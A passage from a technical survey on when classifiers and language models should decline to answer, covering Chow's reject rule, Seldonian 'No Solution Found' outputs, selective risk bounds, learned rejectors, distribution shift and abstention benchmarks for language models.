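A difference between the tasks may explain the results. The wildlife model handed over the whole question, while the medical model answered part of its question and left gaps that clinicians could misread. In both experiments, the model declined because its answer was likely to be wrong, and a correct answer existed for the person to find. Neither experiment tested people who must choose which rule to break. Those people would at least need to know which rules conflict, and ⊥ alone does not include that information.

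Handing cases to people also depends on how many cases there are and how much time is available. In the wildlife project, deferring 1% of photographs would leave people about 1,000 a month to examine instead of 109,000, or at most three hours of work instead of 302. But the head-on rule for ACAS Xu applies to aircraft less than a second apart, which leaves no time to ask a person.

### Algorithms that may return no model

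A training algorithm can also decline to produce a classifier at all. Two years after their first version, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a framework for what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Such an algorithm returns either a trained model or the message "No Solution Found" (NSF). It must satisfy

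Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the training data, and a(D) is the output of algorithm a after training on D. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The user chooses g and δ, the largest acceptable probability of receiving an unacceptable model. If many users each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of them should receive an unacceptable model.

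The algorithms in the paper use one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the other to test it, because testing a model on the data used to choose it would bias the result in its favor. The test calculates a cautious upper limit for g. If the limit is at most zero, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns NSF.

Suppose the courier will accept a model only if it misroutes at most 10% of parcels, with δ = 0.05. A candidate misroutes 4 of 100 test parcels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds whatever the distribution of the data, puts the upper limit at

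0.04 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 100)) ≈ 0.16

That is above 10%, so the algorithm returns NSF. With the same error rate on 1,000 parcels, the limit falls to about 8% and the model passes. Student's t-test, a less cautious method, would give about 7% with just 100 parcels, but it relies on an assumption about the data that is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

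With too little data, there may be no way to train a model and guarantee its behaviour. Thomas and colleagues therefore define "No Solution Found" (NSF) as an acceptable output, so that g(NSF) ≤ 0 for every constraint. An algorithm that always returns NSF then satisfies all the constraints, which proves that at least one Seldonian algorithm exists. The 2017 version printed the condition as g(NSF) > 0, which would have counted every refusal as a failure. The later supplement reverses the sign.

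The convention has the same drawback as counting ⊥ as safe, because an algorithm that always declines satisfies it but is useless. Thomas and colleagues do not forbid such an algorithm, but they expect designers to use a measure of usefulness that scores it low, and then to look for one that declines less often. A condition as strict as forewarning would be impossible to meet here, since limited data cannot settle whether an acceptable model exists. The courier's candidate may have had a true error rate of 4% when the algorithm rejected it. More data can overcome this kind of refusal, unlike one caused by conflicting rules.

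In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the Seldonian algorithm adjusted the rule that sets a patient's insulin dose before meals. The constraint was that a new rule must not increase low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often proposed rules that did increase it, even though its training penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Until it found an improvement, the patient stayed on the original rule.

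That original rule is a fallback, and Thomas and colleagues say their approach suits applications that already have one. They acknowledge that some applications require a decision other than NSF, and that their framework may not be viable there.

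## When is it better to decline because the answer is probably wrong?

A classifier should decline when its best answer has a higher expected loss than a refusal. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) formalized this rule. Chow's rule assumes that every class is a permitted answer, so the only uncertainty is which one is correct.

### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and a refusal cost d. If the most probable class has probability p at the current input, choosing it costs 1 − p on average, because it is wrong with that probability. Declining always costs d. Answering is at least as cheap as declining if 1 − p ≤ d, which gives the rule

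answer if p ≥ 1 − d, otherwise decline

The total loss is the sum of the losses at individual inputs, so choosing the option with the lower loss at each input minimizes the total.

With d = 0.2, the machine that reads postcodes should answer only if its best reading is at least 80% likely.

| Possible readings of the digit | Average cost of answering | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (99%), 9 (1%) | 0.01 | answer 4 |
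| 3 (85%), 8 (15%) | 0.15 | answer 3 |
| 5 (78%), 6 (12%), 8 (10%) | 0.22 | decline |
| 1 (55%), 7 (45%) | 0.45 | decline |

The machine declines the 5 even though no other reading comes close, because the two unlikely readings together make an error too probable.

Real costs rarely come as 0, 1 and d, but Chow gives a formula for converting them:

d = (cost of refusal − cost of correct answer) / (cost of error − cost of correct answer)

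If a correct reading costs 1 cent, a clerk's reading 21 cents and a misdirected letter 101 cents, then d = 20/100 = 0.2.

A classifier has no reason to decline once d is high enough. With two classes, the better guess is right at least half the time, so the limit is 0.5. With ten digits, the limit is 0.9.

### How errors and refusals change with d

Two measures describe a classifier that can decline. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. If a classifier answers for 900 of 1,000 digits and misreads 18 of those 900, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%.

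Chow works out an example with two equally common classes and one measurement that follows a bell curve of the same width in each. The measurement could be the length of a digit's top stroke, which is short in a 1 and long in a 7. Suppose the class averages are two standard deviations apart. At d = 0.2, the rule then declines whenever the stroke length is within 0.69 standard deviations of the midpoint between them. Chow's formulas give the following rates.

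| Cost of refusing, d | Refused | Misread, as a share of all digits | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.4 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| 0.3 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.01 | 90.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Each further reduction in errors takes more refusals. Lowering the threshold d from 0.5 to 0.4 adds about two refusals for every error it prevents, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds about seven. Most of the refused digits would have been read correctly. Chow proved that preventing one more error at threshold d takes 1/d more refusals, because an input at the threshold has a probability d of being misread.

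The same fact makes it possible to calculate the error rate without finding a single error. As d rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the machine starts to answer on another 18.7% of digits, each with an error probability between 0.1 and 0.2. At an average of 0.15, they add about 2.8 percentage points of errors, close to the true figure of 2.7. Adding up such steps from zero gives

E(d) = −∫₀ᵈ t dR(t)

where E is the share of all inputs misread and R is the share refused. A postal service can count refusals automatically, whereas finding errors takes human inspection.

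The calculation depends on correct probabilities. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, tried it with normal distributions estimated from samples and found that the calculation underestimated the error rate. The fewer samples an engineer has relative to the number of measurements, the less they should rely on it.

Engineers can also calculate an upper limit on the refusal rate in advance. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) shows that, for two classes, the refusal rate is at most the error rate the classifier would have if it never refused, divided by d. This is because each refused input would have had a probability of error above d. If a machine misreads 2% of digits when it must answer every time, then at d = 0.2 it will refuse at most 10% of them. This limit also assumes that the probabilities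 are correct.

### Three ways to state the goal

It can be difficult to assign a numerical penalty to a refusal. A hospital, for example, may be unable to compare the harm of a wrong diagnosis with the loss of an hour of a specialist's time. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compare Chow's formulation, which needs such a penalty, with two that do not. They credit the other two to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek.

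| Formulation | What the user sets | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | cost of a refusal | lowest average cost |
| Bounded-improvement | highest acceptable selective risk | highest coverage |
| Bounded-abstention | lowest acceptable coverage | lowest selective risk |

The bounded-improvement version suits a laboratory that must keep its errors below a contractual limit, while bounded abstention suits a sorting office whose clerks can examine a limited number of letters a day.

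Franc and colleagues write a selective classifier as a pair (h, c). Here h(x) is the predicted class and c(x) is the probability of answering at x, which is usually 0 or 1. With E for the average over inputs and their true classes, and ℓ for the cost of an error, the two measures are

coverage: φ = E[c(x)]

selective risk: E[ℓ(y, h(x)) · c(x)] / φ

If every error has a loss of 1, the second expression is the error rate on the answered inputs. Errors can also have different losses. Suppose that reading a 7 as a 1 has a loss of 3, while the opposite mistake has a loss of 1. If a digit is 90% likely to be a 1 and 10% likely to be a 7, answering "1" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. With d = 0.2, the machine should decline although it is 90% sure. It should therefore compare the threshold with the expected loss of the best answer, r(x), which equals 1 − p only when all errors have the same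 loss.

### Why all three lead to a threshold

Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations have an optimal solution of the same form. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected cost, then applies

- answer if r(x) < α
- answer with probability ν if r(x) = α
- decline if r(x) > α

An exchange argument shows that an optimal classifier answers first on the inputs with the lowest expected error, r(x). If a classifier answers on a group of digits with an expected error of 0.3 and declines an equally large group with an expected error of 0.1, swapping the two groups reduces selective risk without changing coverage, so the original choice was not the best for that coverage. Under a floor on coverage, the optimal classifier stops when it has answered on enough inputs to meet the floor. Under a cap on selective risk, it continues until the average r(x) over the answered inputs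 reaches the cap.

The cap on selective risk and the threshold for declining are different numbers. In the bell-curve example, a cap of 6.8% requires a threshold of 20%, because the many easy digits offset the few answered with a 15% or 19% chance of error. An engineer who used 6.8% as the threshold would refuse 61% of the digits instead of 33%.

The random choice at α matters when many inputs have the same expected error. Chow gives an example with two equally common classes, A and B. A's measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B's between 0.5 and 2.5. The ranges overlap between 0.5 and 1, where 37.5% of all inputs fall. In this overlap, A is twice as likely as B, so the best answer is A, with an error probability of one third.

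A fixed threshold must either answer throughout the overlap or decline throughout it. Answering gives full coverage and a risk of 12.5%, while declining gives 62.5% coverage and no errors. If the user caps risk at 5%, answering exceeds the cap and declining refuses more than necessary. Answering on a randomly chosen 29% of the overlap brings the risk to the 5% cap and raises coverage to 73.5%, but two identical measurements may then be treated differently. The cost-based version never needs this randomization, because answering and declining are equally good when r(x) = d.

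In the cost-based version, the threshold α equals d, but in the other two it depends on the distribution of inputs and has to be estimated. In *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) set a limit on refusals and estimate the threshold from unlabelled inputs, since counting refusals does not require the correct answers. They add a safety margin to the estimate to be nearly certain of staying within the limit. The margin in their proof is about 28 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs and about 3 with a million, so the guarantee is useful only with a great deal of data.

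### Perfect selective classification

Chow's rule requires probabilities. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) developed a classifier that doesn't need them and makes no errors on the inputs it answers. They assume that the correct labels follow a fixed rule, that this rule belongs to a known family of candidate rules (hypotheses), and that the training labels contain no mistakes. The classifier answers only where every hypothesis that fits the training data gives the same label.

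Suppose the courier has always sent parcels by air up to some weight limit and by sea above it, but nobody has recorded the limit. The heaviest parcel that went by air weighed 12 kg, and the lightest that went by sea weighed 15 kg. Any limit of at least 12 kg but less than 15 kg fits these records. Under all of these limits, a 10 kg parcel goes by air and a 20 kg parcel goes by sea, so the classifier can answer for both. A 13 kg parcel would go by air under some of the limits and by sea under others, so the classifier declines.

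The classifier answers only where all the hypotheses that fit the data agree. The true rule is one of those hypotheses, so every answer is correct. No method with the same guarantee can achieve higher coverage. For example, a method that answered "air" for the 13 kg parcel would be wrong if the true limit were 12.5 kg, which the records don't rule out.

With a finite number of hypotheses |F| and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

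coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 93%. With only 1,000 examples, the guarantee falls to 30%. In the same setting with 10,000 examples, an ordinary learner that answers on every input has an error rate of at most about 0.1%, again with 95% probability. Refusing up to 7% of inputs to remove those errors makes sense only if an error is far worse than a refusal.

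Coverage can be worse when the family of hypotheses is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two classes of points lying on two curved arcs, with straight lines as the hypotheses. The region where all lines that fit the training data agree on a class is a polygon that touches the arc only at its corners, which are training points. A new point on the arc almost certainly falls outside this region, so coverage is zero however many training examples there are.

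For inputs drawn from a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, coverage provably approaches 100% as the number of examples grows. But the bound on refusals contains the factor (log m)^(k²)/m, where m is the number of examples and k is the number of input measurements. With a million examples and natural logarithms, this factor is about 0.04 for two measurements, but for ten it is a number with more than 100 digits. The bound is therefore useless for ten measurements, although actual coverage may be much better than it implies.

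A program can apply the method without listing every hypothesis. For each new input, it adds the input to the training data with one label and checks whether any hypothesis fits, then does the same with the other label. It declines if both labels fit. For straight-line classifiers, each check means testing whether a line can separate two sets of points, and fast algorithms exist for that.

This rule resembles forewarning, the condition on when a safety wrapper returns ⊥. Both are "if and only if" conditions that involve no probabilities and rule out needless refusals. They react to opposite situations, however:

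- A forewarning wrapper declines ⟺ the rules leave no permitted output.
- A perfect selective classifier declines ⟺ the data leave more than one possible label.

If several outputs are permitted, the wrapper picks one, because they are all safe. But if air and sea are both possible labels for the 13 kg parcel, picking one would risk an error. A method that returns sets of labels could report both. A new record showing that a 14 kg parcel went by air would settle which label is correct.

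The closest counterpart to contradictory rules is a set of training examples that no hypothesis fits, as would happen if a clerk had once sent a 16 kg parcel by air. The statement "all fitting hypotheses agree" is then true of every input, but only because there are no fitting hypotheses. The guarantee therefore fails for every input, because the classifier has no basis for an answer.

Since real data usually contain such exceptions, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, aim only for a classifier that matches the best hypothesis in the family whenever it answers. That hypothesis may itself make errors. They show that, under certain conditions, the share of refused inputs shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The exact method requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which is often too hard to compute.

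### Learning a separate rejector

The simplest way to apply Chow's rule is to train a classifier and decline whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, show that this can fail when the predictor comes from a limited family.

In one example, a classifier assigns a single input x to one of two classes, plus or minus. The label is equally likely to be plus or minus when x is below 2, always minus from 2 to 5, and always plus above 5. The best predictor with a single cut-off is h(x) = x − 5, which predicts plus when h is positive and minus when it is negative. If the penalty for declining is less than 0.5, the classifier should decline when x is below 2 and answer everywhere else.

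The usual measure of confidence here is the distance from the cut-off, |x − 5|. This distance is 4 at x = 1, where the answer is as likely to be wrong as right, but only 1 at x = 4, where the answer is certain. A threshold high enough to make the model decline at x = 1 would make it decline everywhere from 1 to 9.

This is consistent with Chow's rule, which would decline at x = 1 because the true probability of each class there is 0.5. The threshold fails here because |x − 5| does not track the true probability. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) notes that thresholds may also fail if the model is not calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right.

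Cortes and colleagues therefore train two functions together, a predictor h and a rejector r. The classifier answers if r(x) > 0 and declines otherwise. In the example, r(x) = x − 2 gives exactly the right refusals. For a refusal cost c, the loss on one example is

1 if r(x) > 0 and the prediction is wrong; c if r(x) ≤ 0; otherwise 0

This is Chow's cost again, but it jumps between values, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Cortes and colleagues replace it with a smoother function that is never smaller. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, one version is

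max{ 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c·(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 }

The first term penalises answering when the predictor's score favours the wrong class, and the second penalises declining. If h and r could be any functions, minimising the average of this expression would give the same predictions and refusals as Chow's rule.

With imperfect training, the guarantee depends on c, the penalty for refusing. If the smoother loss is ε above its minimum, the true loss is at most ε / ((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) above its minimum. The multiplier is about 2 at c = 0.2 but 18 at c = 0.45, so the guarantee weakens as the penalty for refusing approaches the penalty for guessing.

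### More than two classes

Extending this method to more classes proved difficult. In 2019, Ni and co-authors left open whether any smooth loss of this kind would lead to the best predictor and rejector. Mao and colleagues found several that do. They also cover training in two stages, where engineers keep an existing predictor and train only the rejector. Engineers can then add refusals to a predictor that took days to train without retraining it.

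Another approach treats refusal as an extra class with its own score, so the model declines when that score is the highest. Mao and colleagues give an example where the extra class makes the task harder. Points are spread over a disc that a straight line divides in two. The two labels are equally likely for every point on one side of the line, while on the other side a second straight line separates the classes perfectly.

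A linear predictor and a linear rejector solve this example with one line each. Suppose refusal is instead an extra class. The two ordinary classes have scores f and −f, where f is the linear function that separates them, so the refusal score must exceed |f| on one side of the rejector's line and nowhere else. No linear function does this in the example. A more complex function could, so the drawback concerns simple models and may matter less for large neural networks.

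### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule can give a confident answer to an input unlike anything the classifier has encountered. In the bell-curve example, we can measure the top stroke in standard deviations from the midpoint, with the average 1 at −1 and the average 7 at +1. A mark with a top stroke of 10 is nine standard deviations beyond the average 7, so it is probably a smudge or part of a drawing. But if it must be a 1 or a 7, the chance that it is a 1 is only about two in a billion, so the rule answers "7" even with d = 0.01.

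The formula for the probability explains the result. With equally common classes, it is

P(7 | x) = F(x | 7) / (F(x | 1) + F(x | 7))

where F(x | 7) measures how often a 7 produces the measurement x. At x = 10 both values of F are tiny, but only their ratio affects the answer. Detecting the smudge requires looking at the denominator, which shows how rare the measurement is overall.

The digit that could be a 1 or a 7 calls for ambiguity rejection, and the smudge calls for novelty rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues explain how this choice affects the rejector's design. One type of rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor and never receives the predictor's output. It can be added to any predictor and saves computation on the inputs it refuses, but it cannot learn where the predictor makes mistakes, so engineers normally use it only for novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection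 needs either a rejector that uses the predictor's output or a single model trained to both predict and reject. A combined model can adjust its predictions and refusals to each other, but it may require a new training algorithm.

Ambiguity can also arise when the input contains enough information but the model is too simple to use it, as when a straight line has to separate classes with a curved boundary. A more flexible model could then reduce refusals, though it would usually need more training data.

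Perfect selective classification does not reliably catch unfamiliar inputs either. The courier may never have handled a 500 kg parcel, but under every weight limit that fits the records it would go by sea, so the classifier answers "sea". That answer is correct if the old rule applies at any weight. If no carrier accepts such a parcel, the answer is wrong because the assumption behind the guarantee is false.

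A system that must handle both kinds of doubt therefore needs two tests. A novelty filter would accept a stroke exactly at the midpoint, because such strokes are common among both 1s and 7s, but Chow's rule would decline it at any d below 0.5. The novelty filter would decline the smudge, which Chow's rule would accept.

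## How well do trained models choose which inputs to decline?

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is correct, but a trained network supplies only an estimate. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their estimates separate correct answers from mistakes. To account for this, engineers usually test the network on held-out examples and choose a confidence threshold from the results. How well the threshold works depends on how the network ranks its inputs by confidence and on whether later inputs resemble the held-out ones.

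### A threshold on the softmax probability

The usual estimate comes from the softmax function, which turns the logits y₁, …, y_m into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(y_m))

The courier's logits of 4.1 for air, 2.7 for road and −0.3 for sea become 79%, 20% and 1%. The network answers if the highest percentage reaches a threshold and declines otherwise. An engineer can't assume that 79% is a real probability, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all three logits by ten would raise the 79% to over 99.99%.

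Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a way around this for deep networks in 2017, as Gogulapati recounts in *ShiftGuard* (2026). The engineer sets a limit on selective risk, the error rate on answered inputs, and collects labelled examples that the network has not trained on. For each candidate threshold, the engineer counts the examples that the network would answer, m, and the errors among them, k. The upper limit U on the true error rate is the solution of

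Pr(at most k errors in m answers, if the error rate is U) = δ

If the true error rate were above U, the probability of seeing so few errors would be less than δ. Among the thresholds for which U is within the limit, the engineer chooses the one at which the model answers most often.

With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − U)^m = δ. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% then takes 59 correct answers in a row. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the engineer divides δ by the number of rules tried. Gogulapati compared 315 rules, which raises the requirement to 171 correct answers.

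The network in that test correctly classified 92.92% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With 1,000 calibration images, a 5% limit, and a threshold on entropy, which measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are, the network answered 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The highest softmax probability separated errors from correct answers almost equally well. Adding a third signal, the distance from typical examples of the predicted class, reduced the share answered to 80.61%. The test used one network and only clean images.

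Some engineers pick a threshold whose observed error rate is low enough, without calculating an upper bound on the true error rate. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this on simulated data with 200 calibration examples and a 5% error limit. The error rate on new data exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials. When they used an upper bound to choose the threshold, the error rate never exceeded 5%, but the classifier answered almost nothing because 200 examples were too few to prove such a low error rate.

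Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet (2019) instead trains the network to decline. It adds a second output, called a selection head, that determines whether the network answers. Training reduces errors on the selected inputs while keeping coverage, the share of inputs answered, near or above a target. Without that target, the network could avoid errors by answering very few inputs.

### The gap to an ideal ordering

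A selective classifier would do best if it answered on all the inputs it gets right before any that it gets wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal ordering as a benchmark. If a model has accuracy a when it answers every input, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

A machine that reads 900 of 1,000 digits correctly could answer 90% of them without an error by declining the 100 it misreads. At 95% coverage it would have to include 50 errors, so its best possible accuracy would be 900/950, or 94.7%. The selective classification gap, Δ(c), is the ideal accuracy at coverage c minus the actual accuracy. In Gogulapati's test, the ideal accuracy at 84.82% coverage was 100% and the actual accuracy was 97.95%, so the gap was 2.05 percentage points.

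Rabanser and Papernot give an upper limit on the gap as the sum of five parts.

| Part | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | the input does not determine the class |
| Approximation error | the model predicts less well than the best possible classifier |
| Ranking error | the model answers on the wrong inputs |
| Statistical noise | the test set has only n examples, which adds a term proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n) |
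| Remaining error | training was imperfect or the inputs have changed |

To define ranking error, let η_h(x) be the probability that the model's answer at x is correct. If A is the set of inputs the model answers and A* is the equally large set with the highest η_h, then

ranking error = E[η_h(x) | x in A*] − E[η_h(x) | x in A]

Suppose half the digits are printed and half are handwritten, and the machine has a 99% chance of reading each printed digit correctly and an 81% chance for each handwritten one. At 50% coverage, it should answer only on the printed digits, which gives 99% accuracy. If it chose digits at random, its accuracy would be 90%, so its ranking error would be nine points. Even perfect ranking by probability would leave accuracy one point short of 100%, because every printed digit has the same chance of being misread.

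Rabanser and Papernot's formula for approximation error needs a correction. For two classes, it averages the difference between η_h, the probability that the model's prediction is correct, and the probability of class 1. Suppose a model always predicts class 1, which has a 10% chance of being correct at every input. At 10% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 10%, a gap of 90 points. But the noise term is 10 points and the printed approximation and ranking terms are both zero, so the stated upper limit on the gap fails. Comparing η_h with the probability of the more likely class gives an approximation error of 80 points, and the limit then holds. Even with this correction, the terms overlap, so their sum can be much larger than the gap.

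The experiments measure the gap directly and average it over all coverage levels, so they don't depend on that formula. The gap was smaller for more powerful image classifiers and larger on images that human labellers disagreed about. Google's language model Gemma 3 showed the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The average gap was 10.7 points for the version with 4 billion parameters and 8.2 for the one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to irreducible noise, but they sorted the questions by how far humans and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter may also contain clear but difficult questions.

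In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) used the same measure to compare SelectiveNet with ordinary networks on four image datasets. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Images | Ordinary network | SelectiveNet | Five networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
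| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

SelectiveNet beat the ordinary network on three of the four sets. However, Rabanser ranked inputs by SelectiveNet's softmax probability and ignored its selection head, because of earlier evidence that this works better. The improvement must therefore have come from how SelectiveNet trains the classifier. SelectiveNet also needed a separate network for each of five coverage targets.

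### Does recalibrating the scores close the gap?

Engineers often improve a network's calibration by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. A T above 1 reduces the confidence of an overconfident network.

Many calibration methods change confidence scores without changing their order, as temperature scaling does with two classes. At a given coverage, the model then answers the same inputs as before, so the gap cannot change.

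With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order in which a model's confidence ranks inputs. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At temperature T = 1 the confidences are 57.6% and 51.2%, so the model would answer the first input before the second. At T = 3 they are 41.1% and 42.8%, which reverses the order.

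They argue that such swaps are rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since two inputs stay swapped once the temperature passes the point where they tie. Their experiments, which tested four methods on CIFAR-100, are better evidence. The figures below, as printed in Rabanser's thesis, give the average gap followed by the average calibration error, both in percentage points.

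| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 8.6, 14.2 | 3.3, 5.2 | 3.1, 6.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5, 0.8 | 3.3, 4.5 | 3.2, 5.0 |
| Self-adaptive training | 8.1, 11.6 | 2.8, 3.4 | 2.8, 4.6 |
| Five networks averaged | 6.5, 1.9 | 2.6, 2.6 | 2.6, 3.0 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts doubtful labels while the network learns, reduced the gap slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most but took about five times as much computation.

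Recalibration still helps engineers who apply Chow's threshold of 1 − d directly, because that rule depends on correct probabilities, but it does little for those who set the threshold by counting errors on held-out data.

Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a better ranking was possible by training a small extra network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the extra network hardly improved on the classifier's own confidence. It did much better on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, so the classifier's features contained information about its mistakes that the softmax probability did not capture. For the averaged networks, the extra network added little.

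### When the inputs change

The guarantee on a threshold assumes that the calibration examples and later inputs come from the same population. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as they added more blur, noise and other damage to CIFAR-10 images. It also widened when a cancer detector received tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied its training data.

Zhou and Wang measured how often a threshold breaks its guarantee after such a change. In one test, a detector had to tell real photographs from fakes made by seven image generators, and an error meant accepting a fake as real. They calibrated the threshold on real photographs and fakes from four of the generators, then tested it on fakes from the other three. The guarantee allowed the error rate to exceed its limit in at most 10% of trials.

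With a limit of 20%, the threshold failed in 6% of trials, but the failure rate depended on which generators were new. The threshold never failed when the new generators included at most one of the three hardest. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. That last figure probably rests on about three of the 100 trials, because only one of the 35 ways to choose three generators out of seven includes all the hardest ones. Even so, the average failure rate is a poor guide to whether the threshold will fail for a particular set of new generators.

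In simulated data with larger differences between groups, failures reached 27% to 30% at error limits of 10% and 20%. Zhou and Wang then set a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. At the 10% limit, this cut failures from 27% to 1% but reduced coverage from 62% to 2%.

Better repairs depend on what has changed. If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that this restores the guarantee when they know how much more common each kind of input has become. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a related repair on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the accuracy of accepted answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting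 raised accuracy to 93.5% but left the system answering only 45.5% of requests.

Reweighting fails if the inputs look the same but their correct answers have changed, as when a courier adopts a new policy for the same parcels. Detecting this change requires new labels. In the CLINC tests, recalibrating with new labels roughly halved coverage when 5% of outcomes had changed, and at 10% the system declined every input.

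A system could also decline whenever an input looks unfamiliar. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that distance from familiar data predicts errors for some changes in the data but not others. Unfamiliar classes may be easy to tell apart, while a system may confidently give a wrong answer to a question that resembles familiar ones. The paper concludes that no guarantee on selective risk is possible for changes that the calibration data do not include.

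### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can decline in words, by writing "I don't know" or by pointing out that a question rests on a false assumption. Kirichenko and co-authors published AbstentionBench in 2025 to test this. It mixes answerable questions with others that have no answer as posed, so a model cannot score well by always declining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of its prompts, of which 44.7% were unanswerable, often because they left out necessary information. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench also showed that training models to reason at length makes them worse at abstaining.

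The benchmark has no category for a question that has an answer but is too hard for the model. A model that declines a very difficult mathematics problem therefore looks overcautious, even if its answer would have been wrong.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorts a model's responses into correct answers, wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, uncertainty about the answer can help to detect wrong answers, but detecting unanswerable questions requires a different signal. A single confidence threshold is therefore unlikely to detect both.

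"Unanswerable" can also be a matter of degree. *DeclineCraft* (2026) takes the answers to its unanswerable questions from pages published after a cut-off date. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose stated training data end before any of those pages appeared, still scored 19.8% accuracy on these questions, the highest of any model tested without a search tool. It attempted most of them, and some of its guesses were right.

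Without search, the models denied the premise in 32.4% of all their responses to these questions, compared with 13.8% when they could search once. *DeclineCraft* counts such a denial as declining. But a user who asks about a real recent event is worse off being told that it never happened than being told "I don't know".

### Deciding before or during the answer

A language model that reasons step by step can spend a long time on an answer that turns out to be wrong. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the model stop partway. After each token, a word or piece of a word, a small added network reads the model's internal state and estimates V, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The model stops if

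V < r

where a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining r. This is Chow's rule with r = 1 − d, applied repeatedly as new evidence arrives.

The table shows results on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, when each model declined 90% of them. The last column follows from Rabanser and Papernot's formula, since both models solved more than 10% of the problems.

| Model | Accuracy answering everything | Best alternative method | Stopping partway | Ideal ordering |
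|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% | 100% |

Stopping partway worked much better than the alternatives but still left a 36-point gap for Phi-3. It also saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone. The rule can stop too early, because a line of reasoning that looks hopeless may recover. Davidov and colleagues prove that being able to stop at any point is at least as good as checking once at a fixed point, but only if no such recoveries happen before that point and the estimates of V are exact.

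In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Each model first tried every problem five times, and a mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds once in five attempts will usually fail on a single try.

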